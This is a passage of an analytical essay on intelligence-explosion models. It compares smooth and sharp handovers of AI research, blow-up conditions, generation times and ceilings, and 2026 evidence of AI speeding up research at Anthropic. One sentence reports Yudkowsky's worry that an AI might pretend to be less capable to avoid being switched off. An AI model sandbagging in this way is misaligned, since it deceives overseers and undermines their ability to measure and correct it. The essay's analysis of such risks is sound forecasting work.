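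### How much notice people would get

Suppose observers conclude that something has changed once growth is 10% above its old rate, which in the example means the doubling time has fallen from 18 months to 16.4. With m = 1, this happens when a is only 0.1 and 5.2 years remain. With a sharp switch, it happens after parity, when 2.0 years remain. The difference shrinks if observers need stronger evidence.

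| Growth above the old rate | Years left, m = 1 | Years left, m = 2 | Years left, sharp switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A smooth handover gives more than three extra years of notice to people who can spot a 10% change, and about five extra months to people who wait until growth has doubled. The value of the early warning therefore depends on how well people can measure AI progress. A 10% rise could also easily have other causes, such as a good year for investment.

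Burtsev (2026) gives a further reason for caution in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the strength of the feedback from better AI to further progress, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next. But the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero as the number passes 1, so the process looks like ordinary progress at first.

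However fast research runs, the amplification rate cannot exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the generation time, which is the time an improvement takes to return as a better AI. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a generation time of six months, the effect of an improvement would take at least 3.6 years to double. Burtsev also shows that improvements passing between companies can push the industry's reproduction number above 1 while each company's own number is below 1, so data from a single company could miss the change.

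Yudkowsky also objected that an AI might pretend to be less capable than it was to avoid being switched off. As Astral Codex Ten notes, observers would then see slower growth than expected, followed by a sudden leap, so the handover might look sharp even if it was smooth.

Even observers who measured growth perfectly would have trouble converting it into a date. The first section's rule, that the time left is 1/(ε × current growth rate), assumes a constant ε. In the additive model, when growth is 10% above its old rate, the exponent relating the growth rate to AI's level is only 0.09. The rule gives 21.6 years with that exponent and 2.0 years with the final exponent, ε = 1, but the actual time left is 5.2 years.

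### When smoothing delays the blow-up

All three curves in the comparison rest on the assumption that AI can speed up research before parity but never slow it down, which favours early dates. For any positive m, research is at least as fast as it would be with only the better of the two researchers.

The blow-up comes even earlier if humans and AI complement each other, after 6.4 years with m = 1/2. At that value, an AI workforce with one hundredth of the humans' output makes research 21% faster, and when their outputs are equal, the two together are four times as fast as humans alone. Kendiukhov's chess example suggests that such combinations are possible, although a 21% gain from so weak a partner seems high.

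The opposite happens if AI displaces people before it is as good as they are. Suppose a company has a fixed number of research posts and gives AI a fraction a/(1 + a) of them. Humans in the remaining posts work at speed 1 and AI works at speed a, so the average speed is

(1 + a²)/(1 + a)

In the smooth model, research runs below its old speed until AI reaches parity with human researchers. It is slowest at a = 0.41, when AI holds 29% of the posts and research runs at 83% of its old speed. Parity comes almost a year later than in the sharp model, and the blow-up comes 1.2 years later.

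A well-run company would not make this trade on purpose, but it might do so by misjudging its AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as doing well on benchmarks of AI research, from the broader abilities that matter in the economy. AI could improve more at the narrow abilities than at the broader ones. Burtsev points out that a highly autonomous process may contribute little if its output fails evaluation or is never used in the next system. A manager who judged AI by the number of tasks completed could hand over the work too early and see that number rise even as useful progress slowed.

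Companies might also hand over too late. Cunningham and colleagues stress that regulation or slow adoption may keep humans in research jobs that AI could do. If humans do all the research until AI is three times as good, and AI then takes over completely, the growth rate triples overnight, a jump that Christiano allowed as an exception.

| How AI joins the research | Years from start to blow-up | Years left when growth is 10% above its old rate |
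|---|---|---|
| AI and humans complement each other (m = 1/2) | 6.4 | 9.1 (before the start) |
| AI adds to human effort (m = 1) | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| AI takes over at parity | 12.1 | 2.0 |
| AI takes over at three times the human level | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| AI displaces humans too early | 13.3 | 2.1 |

A late handover delays the blow-up by about a year compared with the switch at parity, but leaves less than nine months' warning. Early displacement delays it even longer, but its first visible sign is a slowdown, which observers could easily take as evidence against a coming explosion.

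The illustration also assumes that a fixed human workforce produces steady exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has needed ever more research effort, because ideas get harder to find. Adding human and AI labour together in the research equation from the first section makes the growth rate of A proportional to

(1 + a)^λ × a^(−β)

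With a fixed human workforce and a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate falls until AI supplies a share β/λ, or 1/r, of the labour. For λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 that share is 72%, which is 2.6 times the human contribution and nearly the same as Erdil's critical ρ for ε = 0.39. In practice, companies have kept adding people and chips. If human effort grows just fast enough to hold progress steady and r is above 1, AI labour speeds up growth from the beginning, as in the illustration. Early acceleration therefore depends on continued investment as well as gradual automation.

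Yudkowsky disputed the claim that a smooth takeoff comes sooner. He objected to treating the date when superintelligence becomes reachable as the same regardless of one's beliefs about how AI develops. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff usually place the large effects of AI further in the future.

The equations partly support him. The worked comparison gives every model the same g, the growth rate with humans alone. Once AI has begun to help, observers see only the current growth rate, and someone who believes the additive model must attribute some of it to AI and infer a lower g.

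Suppose the current growth rate is 0.462. If a is 0.1 today, the blow-up is 5.7 years away in the additive model and 7.1 years away under a sharp switch. If a is 0.5, it is 3.6 years away in the additive model and 3.7 under a sharp switch. If AI has already reached parity, it is 3.0 years away in the additive model and 2.2 under a sharp switch, so in this case the blow-up comes later with a smooth handover.

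## The case for acceleration without a blow-up date

The sharp and smooth models disagree about when growth speeds up. In both, progress follows dA/dt = kA^(1+ε) once AI does the research, and any positive ε leads to a blow-up date, when A becomes infinite. Ord argues that this conclusion depends on the form of the equation. Under some other equations, feedback raises the percentage growth rate forever, but A stays finite at every date. He thinks this outcome is more likely once a model allows for the time each round of improvement takes.

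### The integral test

Let the speed of progress be any positive function of the level reached, dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA then takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up the steps from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total time:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at t*; otherwise, there is no blow-up date. For the power law, the integral is 1/(εkA₀^ε), the formula from the first section. Superexponential growth only requires f(A)/A to rise without limit, so it can occur even when the integral is infinite.

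Some functions meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. The simplest is

dA/dt = kA ln A

The percentage growth rate is k ln A, which rises with A. But the time needed to reach a level A grows like ln(ln A), which has no upper limit. The solution is A(t) = A₀^(e^(kt)), a double exponential, in which ln A grows exponentially.

Kurzweil preferred this equation to the hyperbolic one because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord reached it independently and gives the same justification. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from each other's work. Their combined contribution is then A ln A.

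The table compares the double exponential to an exponential and a hyperbola with ε = 0.1. In all three, A starts at 1,000 researchers and initially grows at the rate in Kendiukhov's example, doubling every 18 months. The entries are years from the start.

| Level of A | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 million | 14.9 | 10.4 | 10.8 |
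| 1 billion | 29.9 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| 1 trillion | 44.8 | 20.7 | 18.9 |
| Infinity | never | never | 21.6 |

While A grows a millionfold, the double exponential and the hyperbola are never more than about five months apart. No one could tell them apart using realistic data from that period, even though only the hyperbola has a blow-up date.

Ord concedes that the zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth is narrow. Replacing ln A with its square brings back the blow-up, and if ideas got even slightly harder to find, that would eventually make growth slower than exponential. He would treat the zone on its own as little more than a curiosity.

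Measurements can tell us only a limited amount about whether the test is met, because the integral runs over every capability level up to infinity, including levels that no AI has reached. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same integral and propose tracking how steeply improvement rises with capability, using logs of benchmark scores, power and bandwidth. If the measured exponent is above 1, the paper's blow-up result applies only if the exponent stays above 1 at all higher levels. Ord therefore counts such a measurement as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at whether the exponent is changing.

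### Rounds of improvement

A differential equation lets every gain feed back instantly. In practice, an improvement has to go into a new system, which someone has to build and test before it can help with the next improvement. Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation with one that moves in steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here A(n) is the level after n rounds. If f(A) = A², the continuous equation blows up. The stepwise version, starting from 2, reaches 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and about 11 trillion in its first five rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is finite after any number of rounds.

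Infinity at a finite date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. Let T(n) be the generation time of round n, meaning how long that round takes. Ord proves that A blows up if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … have a finite sum.
- A(n) grows without limit as n increases.

Solomonoff's four-year series meets both conditions because each round takes half as long as the last. Rounds of constant length never meet the first condition, however large the improvement in each round.

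Ord contrasts two loops to show how much timing matters. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds 1/n to A. The first loop never blows up, despite its enormous gains, because the sum of 1/n is infinite and the rounds therefore take infinite time in total. The second does blow up, even though its gains are tiny and shrinking, because its rounds take a finite total time.

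The theorem's condition for a blow-up is exact, but it is a poor guide to which loop would change the world sooner. If the unit of time is a year, a million rounds take 14.4 years in the loop that never blows up and 13.5 years in the one that does. The blow-up comes after 100.6 years. Fifty years before it, the second loop has completed about 10³⁰ rounds and added only 70 to A. The first loop passes any level that could matter long before then.

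Separating generation time from doubling time is useful in practice. If every round takes six months but multiplies A by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero without a blow-up. A falling doubling time shows that growth is superexponential, but to judge whether it could lead to a blow-up, observers would also need to know how fast the rounds are getting shorter. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

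### A limit on how short a round can be

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. The loops that could improve AI run at very different speeds. Developing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. Improving pretraining takes months, while an AI can redesign the software around itself in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower loops keep producing improvements too.

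If rounds have a minimum length and each one multiplies A by the same factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through four phases:

1. Humans do the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is superexponential.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter, and A grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

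An example with assumed numbers shows how the second phase turns into the third. Suppose each round raises A by 26% and initially takes six months, which gives Kendiukhov's doubling time of 18 months. Then each round takes 10% less time than the one before. If rounds can shorten without limit, infinitely many fit into 60 months and A blows up. The table compares this case with one in which no round takes less than half a month. It shows A as a multiple of its level when the rounds began to shorten.

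| Months elapsed | No minimum | Minimum of half a month |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 48 | 32 | 32 |
| 55 | 203 | 203 |
| 58 | 1,625 | 813 |
| 60 | infinite | 2,048 |
| 72 | – | 524,288 |

The minimum has no effect for the first 55 months. After that, A doubles every six weeks, twelve times as fast as under human research. A hyperbola fitted to the first four years blows up at month 60. Nothing special happens in that month, but a forecast based on the fit would have been right that A was about to leave its old range.

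Ord's second phase is a smooth handover, like those in the previous section. It ends as generation times approach their minimum and the growth rate levels off towards its machine-speed value. A hyperbola can fit only the part of the phase before the growth rate starts to level off.

### A fixed deployment delay

Li and colleagues obtain a similar result from the research equation of the first section. They suppose that an improvement takes a time D to deploy, so that the AI workforce at time t reflects the capability that existed at time t − D. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on current capability:

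dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

For any D above zero, this equation has no blow-up, whatever the returns to research. The proof uses the substitution B = A^β, which turns the equation into

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

where C is a constant and r = λ/β as before. Suppose D is three months. Everything on the right-hand side for the next three months then comes from the past three months, which are already over. It is finite, so B rises by a finite amount. The same argument covers the following three months, and so on indefinitely.

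When r is above 1, growth is still superexponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r in each period of length D. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months.

Adding a delay makes the dates much later. With Li and colleagues' central values and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling in 4.5 months, the model without a delay reaches ten times its starting level in 9.9 months, a thousand times in 15.5 and infinity in 16.7. Solving the delayed equation, with capability constant before the start as they assume for their chart, gives about 16 months for the tenfold rise and 33 for the thousandfold rise. So the delayed model has grown about tenfold by the time the undelayed one reaches infinity. A thousandfold rise in under three years would still be far faster than most plans based on the starting trend seem to allow for.

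The theorem assumes that all the AI labour in the equation is out of date by a fixed delay, D. Li and colleagues point out that the result does not cover systems with an additional channel that feeds back instantly. Better prompts or tools might be such a channel, since they can improve a deployed model without retraining it. Ord would reply that the gains from such a channel soon run out. A blow-up would also be possible if D shrank towards zero fast enough.

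Companies could also remove the blow-up by choice. Li and colleagues consider what happens if part of the AI workforce does something other than improve AI, such as safety research. Diverting a constant share only postpones the blow-up. At λ = 1.40, diverting a fifth of the workforce makes the time to blow-up 37% longer. For growth to become exponential instead of hyperbolic, the diverted share has to rise with capability, to 47% when A is ten times its present level and 85% when A is a thousand times its present level.

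### Whether delays can shrink

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published before Ord's paper, the research group Forethought argued that retraining would slow an explosion without stopping it. Forethought assumed that a leading training run lasts about three months and that frontier models come out one to two years apart.

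The argument starts from an estimate that, with research fully automated, software must double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from two doublings to more than ten. Five doublings correspond to ε = 0.2. But training must also take half as long for the whole cycle to run twice as fast. Developers can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation. The whole cycle therefore runs twice as fast after six software doublings, which corresponds to ε = 0.167, and the time until the blow-up is 20% longer under the remaining-time rule.

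Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace, retraining means it takes two doublings, and the time left doubles. All this assumes that developers can run enough of the training in parallel. If many steps must happen one after another, Forethought accepts that the slowdown could be much greater.

A spreadsheet model in the same note gave a larger delay. In it, a company suddenly automates its research just after a 100-day training run, then splits its computing power between finding better algorithms and continuously retraining the AI. In one case, software took about 16 months to reach infinity, compared with 5 months without retraining. In a case with slower acceleration, the times were 27 and 8 months. Shortening the initial training run to 30 days reduced the 27 months to 16.

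The two calculations differ because they make different assumptions about how AI takes over the research. If automation is gradual, companies have reason to shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over completely. If it is sudden, runs still take three months at that point, so training time is a bigger obstacle than it is after a gradual handover.

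The spreadsheet curve still reaches infinity because the model has no minimum training time. Each day of retraining improves the working AI at once, and the days become ever more productive. This shows that a process that currently takes three months could get shorter, but not that it could take an hour, let alone a millisecond. Forethought expects some other limit to stop the growth before infinity, so its disagreement with Ord is mainly about how far the delays can fall first.

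### Burtsev's reproduction number

Ord's phases need a minimum generation time to end the superexponential growth. In Burtsev's model, harder research can end it instead. The model measures capability by x, which rises as AI needs fewer resources to complete a fixed set of tasks equally well. Because x is a logarithm, a steady rise in x means exponential growth in efficiency. The reproduction number described in the previous section is

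χa/σ

Here a is the recursive gain, not AI's level relative to humans. It is the proportional increase in research productivity that a one-unit rise in x could bring about. The factor χ is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, training and deployment. σ is the proportional loss of productivity from a one-unit rise in x because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

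In the research equation of the first section, a equals λ, σ equals β and χ is 1, so the reproduction number is r. Burtsev's version is more flexible because all three quantities can change as AI improves. Extra staff or chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress alone does not show that this number is above 1.

If the baseline pace of research is constant and feedback is instant, the growth rate of efficiency falls while the reproduction number is below 1 and rises while it is above 1. As the number crosses 1 from below, the growth rate stops falling and looks constant on a chart. One of Burtsev's scenarios shows how long this can last. The reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at 1.06 and then drops below 1 again. Ignoring the half-year feedback delay, the period above 1 lasts nearly five years and raises the growth rate by less than 2%. Without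 feedback, the growth rate would have fallen by 38% over the same range of capability. An observer would see ordinary exponential progress, and would have to know how much harder research was becoming to realise that AI was compensating for it.

The episode ends because the model has a ceiling. Burtsev sets σ = 2/(1 − x), with today's capability at x = 0 and the limit of the current research approach at x = 1. As x approaches 1, σ goes to infinity and the reproduction number falls to zero, no matter how large the gain a is. A new architecture or training method could raise the ceiling and start another episode, so progress might come in several bursts.

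Burtsev compares scenarios with five strengths of feedback, placing artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence four fifths of the way. Burtsev sets the baseline pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys.

| Recursive gain a | Peak reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
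| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These scenarios are illustrations. Burtsev says that no direct measurements yet establish the gain or how quickly research gets harder, and the positions of the two thresholds are also assumptions. None of the scenarios has a blow-up date, but even feedback with a peak reproduction number of 0.2, far too weak to amplify itself, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. Strong feedback has most of its effect after AGI, because its gains accumulate. With a = 15, AGI takes about a fifth as long to arrive as it does without feedback, while the gap between AGI and superintelligence shrinks by a factor of 160.

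### Where growth might stop

A ceiling rules out infinity in any model, but its height matters more than its existence. Ord lists several possible ceilings, and an explosion would stop at the first one it reached. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The energy and matter of one solar system can support only some lower level of intelligence. The best possible silicon chips may fall well short of that level, and so may the best possible neural networks. Training data may lack information about whole areas of skill. The first AI to automate research might also have a weakness that it cannot overcome, and growth would then stall before reaching any of these limits. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an explosion must end in something close to omniscience.

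Jafari and colleagues base their ceilings on engineering limits. Erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. They combine such limits with limits on memory and bandwidth to find conditions under which the integral for t* must be infinite. They also treat a power cap as a way for operators to impose these conditions deliberately. A finite power supply makes a literal singularity impossible, but it doesn't determine how much AI could improve before reaching the limit.

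The early part of a curve gives little information about its ceiling, because a damping term like the one in the first section is tiny at first. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026) gives another example, an equation adapted from a model of temperature change. A negative cubed term in the equation turns a blow-up into a slow rise, then a fast one, then a plateau. The equation is an analogy, and none of its parameters are estimated from data on AI.

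People who expect an explosion generally accept that ceilings exist but argue that they are high. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to the effective limits of software as a parameter in its model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress consists of getting the same capability from less computation and less data, so it doesn't require ever more data, though it does require better data. Once AI surpasses human experts, they can no longer supply that data, and AI will have to produce its own. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not halt it, and notes that reinforcement learning already produces better-than-human data in some areas.

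The first section defended hyperbolas on the grounds that one that fits only briefly can still cover a lot of growth. This defence is strongest if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude up. Ord accepts it but adds that hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description sooner than exponential growth would, though not necessarily at a lower level of capability. In the example with half-month rounds, the hyperbola was accurate until A had grown about 250-fold, which might be all a forecaster needed. But it could not provide a date for infinity, or any reason to expect the growth rate to keep rising after month 55.

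### Danger without a blow-up

A process without a blow-up date can still be dangerous. Ord considers the mildest possible case, in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stays constant. The curve keeps its shape, but a decade of progress happens every year. In Kendiukhov's example, A's doubling time would fall from 18 months to less than eight weeks, so A would rise about a hundredfold each year.

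Ord expects faster progress to leave less time to do safety research, make decisions within companies and understand as a society what is happening. Each new model would be a larger step beyond the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much greater lead in capability, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

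A test for hyperbolic growth could miss this case. Growth would speed up once and then become exponential again, so anyone measuring ε afterwards would get zero.

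## How gradually AI is taking over AI research

How early growth speeds up depends on how AI's contribution to research rises in practice. The models so far mostly reduce that contribution to one number, AI's level relative to human researchers. Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks instead, and let machines take them over one at a time. In AI research, the tasks include writing code, running experiments and deciding which experiments are worth running. The tasks that people still do can hold back the whole process, however fast AI is at the others.

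### Why most of the speed-up can come late

When AI's share of the work rises steadily, most of the acceleration can come near the end. For example, suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and each task has to wait for the one before. AI then does some of the tasks in almost no time, while people do the rest at their old speed. The last column of the table assumes that people also check each task AI does, which takes a tenth of the time they used to spend doing it.

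| Share of the work automated | Days of human work left | Speed-up | Speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |

If the automated share rises by ten percentage points a year, with no jumps, research is 10% faster after about eleven months and twice as fast after five years. In the first nine years, researchers do work that would have taken 23 years at the old pace. They do as much again in the following eleven months, as the automated share goes from 90% to 99%. Checking removes most of this late surge because it limits research to ten times the old pace.

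The example assumes that a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. If AI makes experiments very cheap to set up, a team can run many more of them and worry less about choosing the best ones. Economists capture this with a constant elasticity of substitution model, in which a parameter θ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. (They usually write it as ρ, which means something else in Erdil's equations.) When θ is negative, the remaining human tasks limit progress. If AI does unlimited amounts of a fraction f of the tasks and people move to the rest, the speed-up is at most

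1/(1 − f)^(1 − 1/θ)

As θ goes to minus infinity, the outer exponent falls to 1, and the formula gives the table's speed-ups of 2, 10 and 100. With θ = −0.5, the exponent is 3 and the limits are 8, 1,000 and 1,000,000. Reaching these limits would take enormous amounts of AI labour, but they show how strongly the speed-up depends on θ, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

Human labour also can't replace every input to research. Experiments need chips, and if research needs chips in a fixed proportion to labour, extra AI researchers add nothing once all the chips are in use.

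### Two models of the handover

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) applied this approach to the whole economy, with θ = −0.5. As Astral Codex Ten explains, Davidson ranked AI systems by effective compute, which is the computation used to train them, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He estimated that AI able to do every job would need 10 to a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of jobs (weighted by economic value), and most likely about 10,000 times as much. Better AI would help close this gap by attracting more investment and doing more of the research.

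Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years, and become far better than people within another year. Companies might take longer to put it to use. Feedback is only part of the reason the transition is so short. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year at first, and that rate would close a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute in four years without any acceleration.

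The feedback has more effect once AI can do everything. Davidson supposed that 20,000 researchers needed two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 years of work. By the time AI matched human professionals, a doubling might take a hundred times as much work, because researchers would already have found the easier improvements. But a tenth of the chips that trained such an AI could run 100 million copies of it, which could do those 4 million years of work in about two weeks. Davidson's own rough figure was a month. This assumes the copies can do most of the research in parallel.

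Astral Codex Ten tried to find settings that would prevent an explosion. Making parallel work almost useless prevented one, as did making the bottlenecks almost total. The model's "conservative" settings also prevented one, even with those two parameters back at their usual values, so the explosion was a less robust result than it first seemed. The model originally put human-level AI in 2043 and a surge of investment around 2034, but with newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This change doesn't refute the three-year handover, which depends mainly on the size of the gap in effective compute.

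The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, covers a similar period but looks at AI research in particular. It has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding.
2. AI acquires research taste, meaning the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. AI improves itself without human help.

The model uses the same equations throughout, so it has no built-in switch. Better coding matters less and less, because a company that codes faster still has to wait for chips to run its experiments. In the fastest runs, AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls until more chips arrive. With one developer's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. The developer's own estimates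 were higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy.

The model's median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than in the team's previous model, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The developers say many of their parameter values are intuitive guesses. In late 2026, researchers got their first detailed look at the effect of partial automation inside an AI company.

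### The doubled pace at Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from August to October. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Much of the public evidence comes from an index of benchmark scores, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8).

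METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and they can be hard to separate from AI's help. Anthropic attributed the leap in ability that came with its Claude Mythos Preview model to advances its researchers had made without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests extra training compute as another likely cause. A burst of progress is therefore weak evidence of self-improvement unless someone can rule out the alternatives, as METR tried to do.

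In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If METR is right, this favours a smooth handover. Anthropic's staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with little fully autonomous work so far, and under a sharp switch such an assistant would not affect the pace at all. METR (2026) had earlier criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic had not concluded that its models had crossed the threshold, so a gradual change may be hard to recognise even from inside.

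The acceleration was larger than some forecasters expected. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that engineering had become 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs chips for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. In the 100-day example, engineering would have to take up 35 to 44 of the days to produce the same overall gain. thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Either the bottlenecks are weaker than these forecasters thought, or AI now helps with much more than engineering.

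In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model gave a far higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both figures can be true. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at about half of the work and no faster at the rest, research as a whole speeds up 1.8 times.

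But the polls are poor evidence for any particular number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR gave them very little weight, because employees had put little effort into their answers and speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Controlled measurements have problems too. In METR's early 2025 trial, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in that trial, but its later data are weak because lower pay changed who took part. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made their working time hard to measure.

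The benchmark result also depends on the method. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR thinks Anthropic's models may have been improving unusually slowly before October 2025. If so, some of the later acceleration would be catching up, which could explain the lower figure. The index also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where progress may be faster than in messier work. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

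When unreleased models are included, the growth rate itself seems to have changed. With public models alone, as thezvi points out, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace, but the unreleased models make that much harder to defend. But comparing two periods cannot show whether the growth rate is still rising, as a hyperbola requires, or has settled at a higher level.

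Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. METR had access to the redacted evidence but could not settle this question either, since much of that evidence had several plausible readings. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team.

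The redactions extend to the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help most in judging what happens next. METR saw no sign that algorithms, chips or data would block further progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more evidence came in.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is evidence against the idea that AI must be able to do all of the work before it can do a substantial part of it. The rise of about 25 percentage points in six months also suggests that a smooth handover could be short.

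Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Many other curves fit the same two data points. If February's share was 1%, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches 50% in October 2026 and 99% around June 2027.

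The 26% share alone cannot explain the doubled pace, because it allows at most the 1.35-times speed-up calculated earlier. To reach 1.8 times, people would also have to work a third faster on the other 74%. The comparison is rough, because the share is for August and the doubled pace is for October, but it fits what the staff said about AI as an assistant.

Another weakness of the share is that Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The models might give AI too much or too little credit, and outsiders have no independent ratings to compare. AI can also lead a piece of work without making it go faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still far behind them at choosing goals. AI could therefore take over the well-specified work quickly, raising its share, while progress still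 depended on how fast people could decide what to do next.

People also tend to do more of a task when it becomes easier. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who tried to infer the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from their code output, one commenter considered a strict bottleneck, in which researchers who had spent half their time on things other than coding could at most double their useful code output, however fast AI became at coding. Another commenter reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. In such a team, the number of pieces of work could rise steeply without a matching rise in progress.

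The speed-up also doesn't show how close AI is to parity with human researchers. If research is 1.8 times as fast as with humans alone, the smoothing formula from the worked comparison puts AI at 80% of the human level when the two contributions simply add up, at only 12% when humans and AI complement each other (m = 1/2), and at 180% under a sharp switch with ε = 1. The 180% figure is hard to reconcile with a company where people still choose the goals, and the 12% figure fits best with AI that works mainly as an assistant.

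### Google DeepMind's mixed evidence

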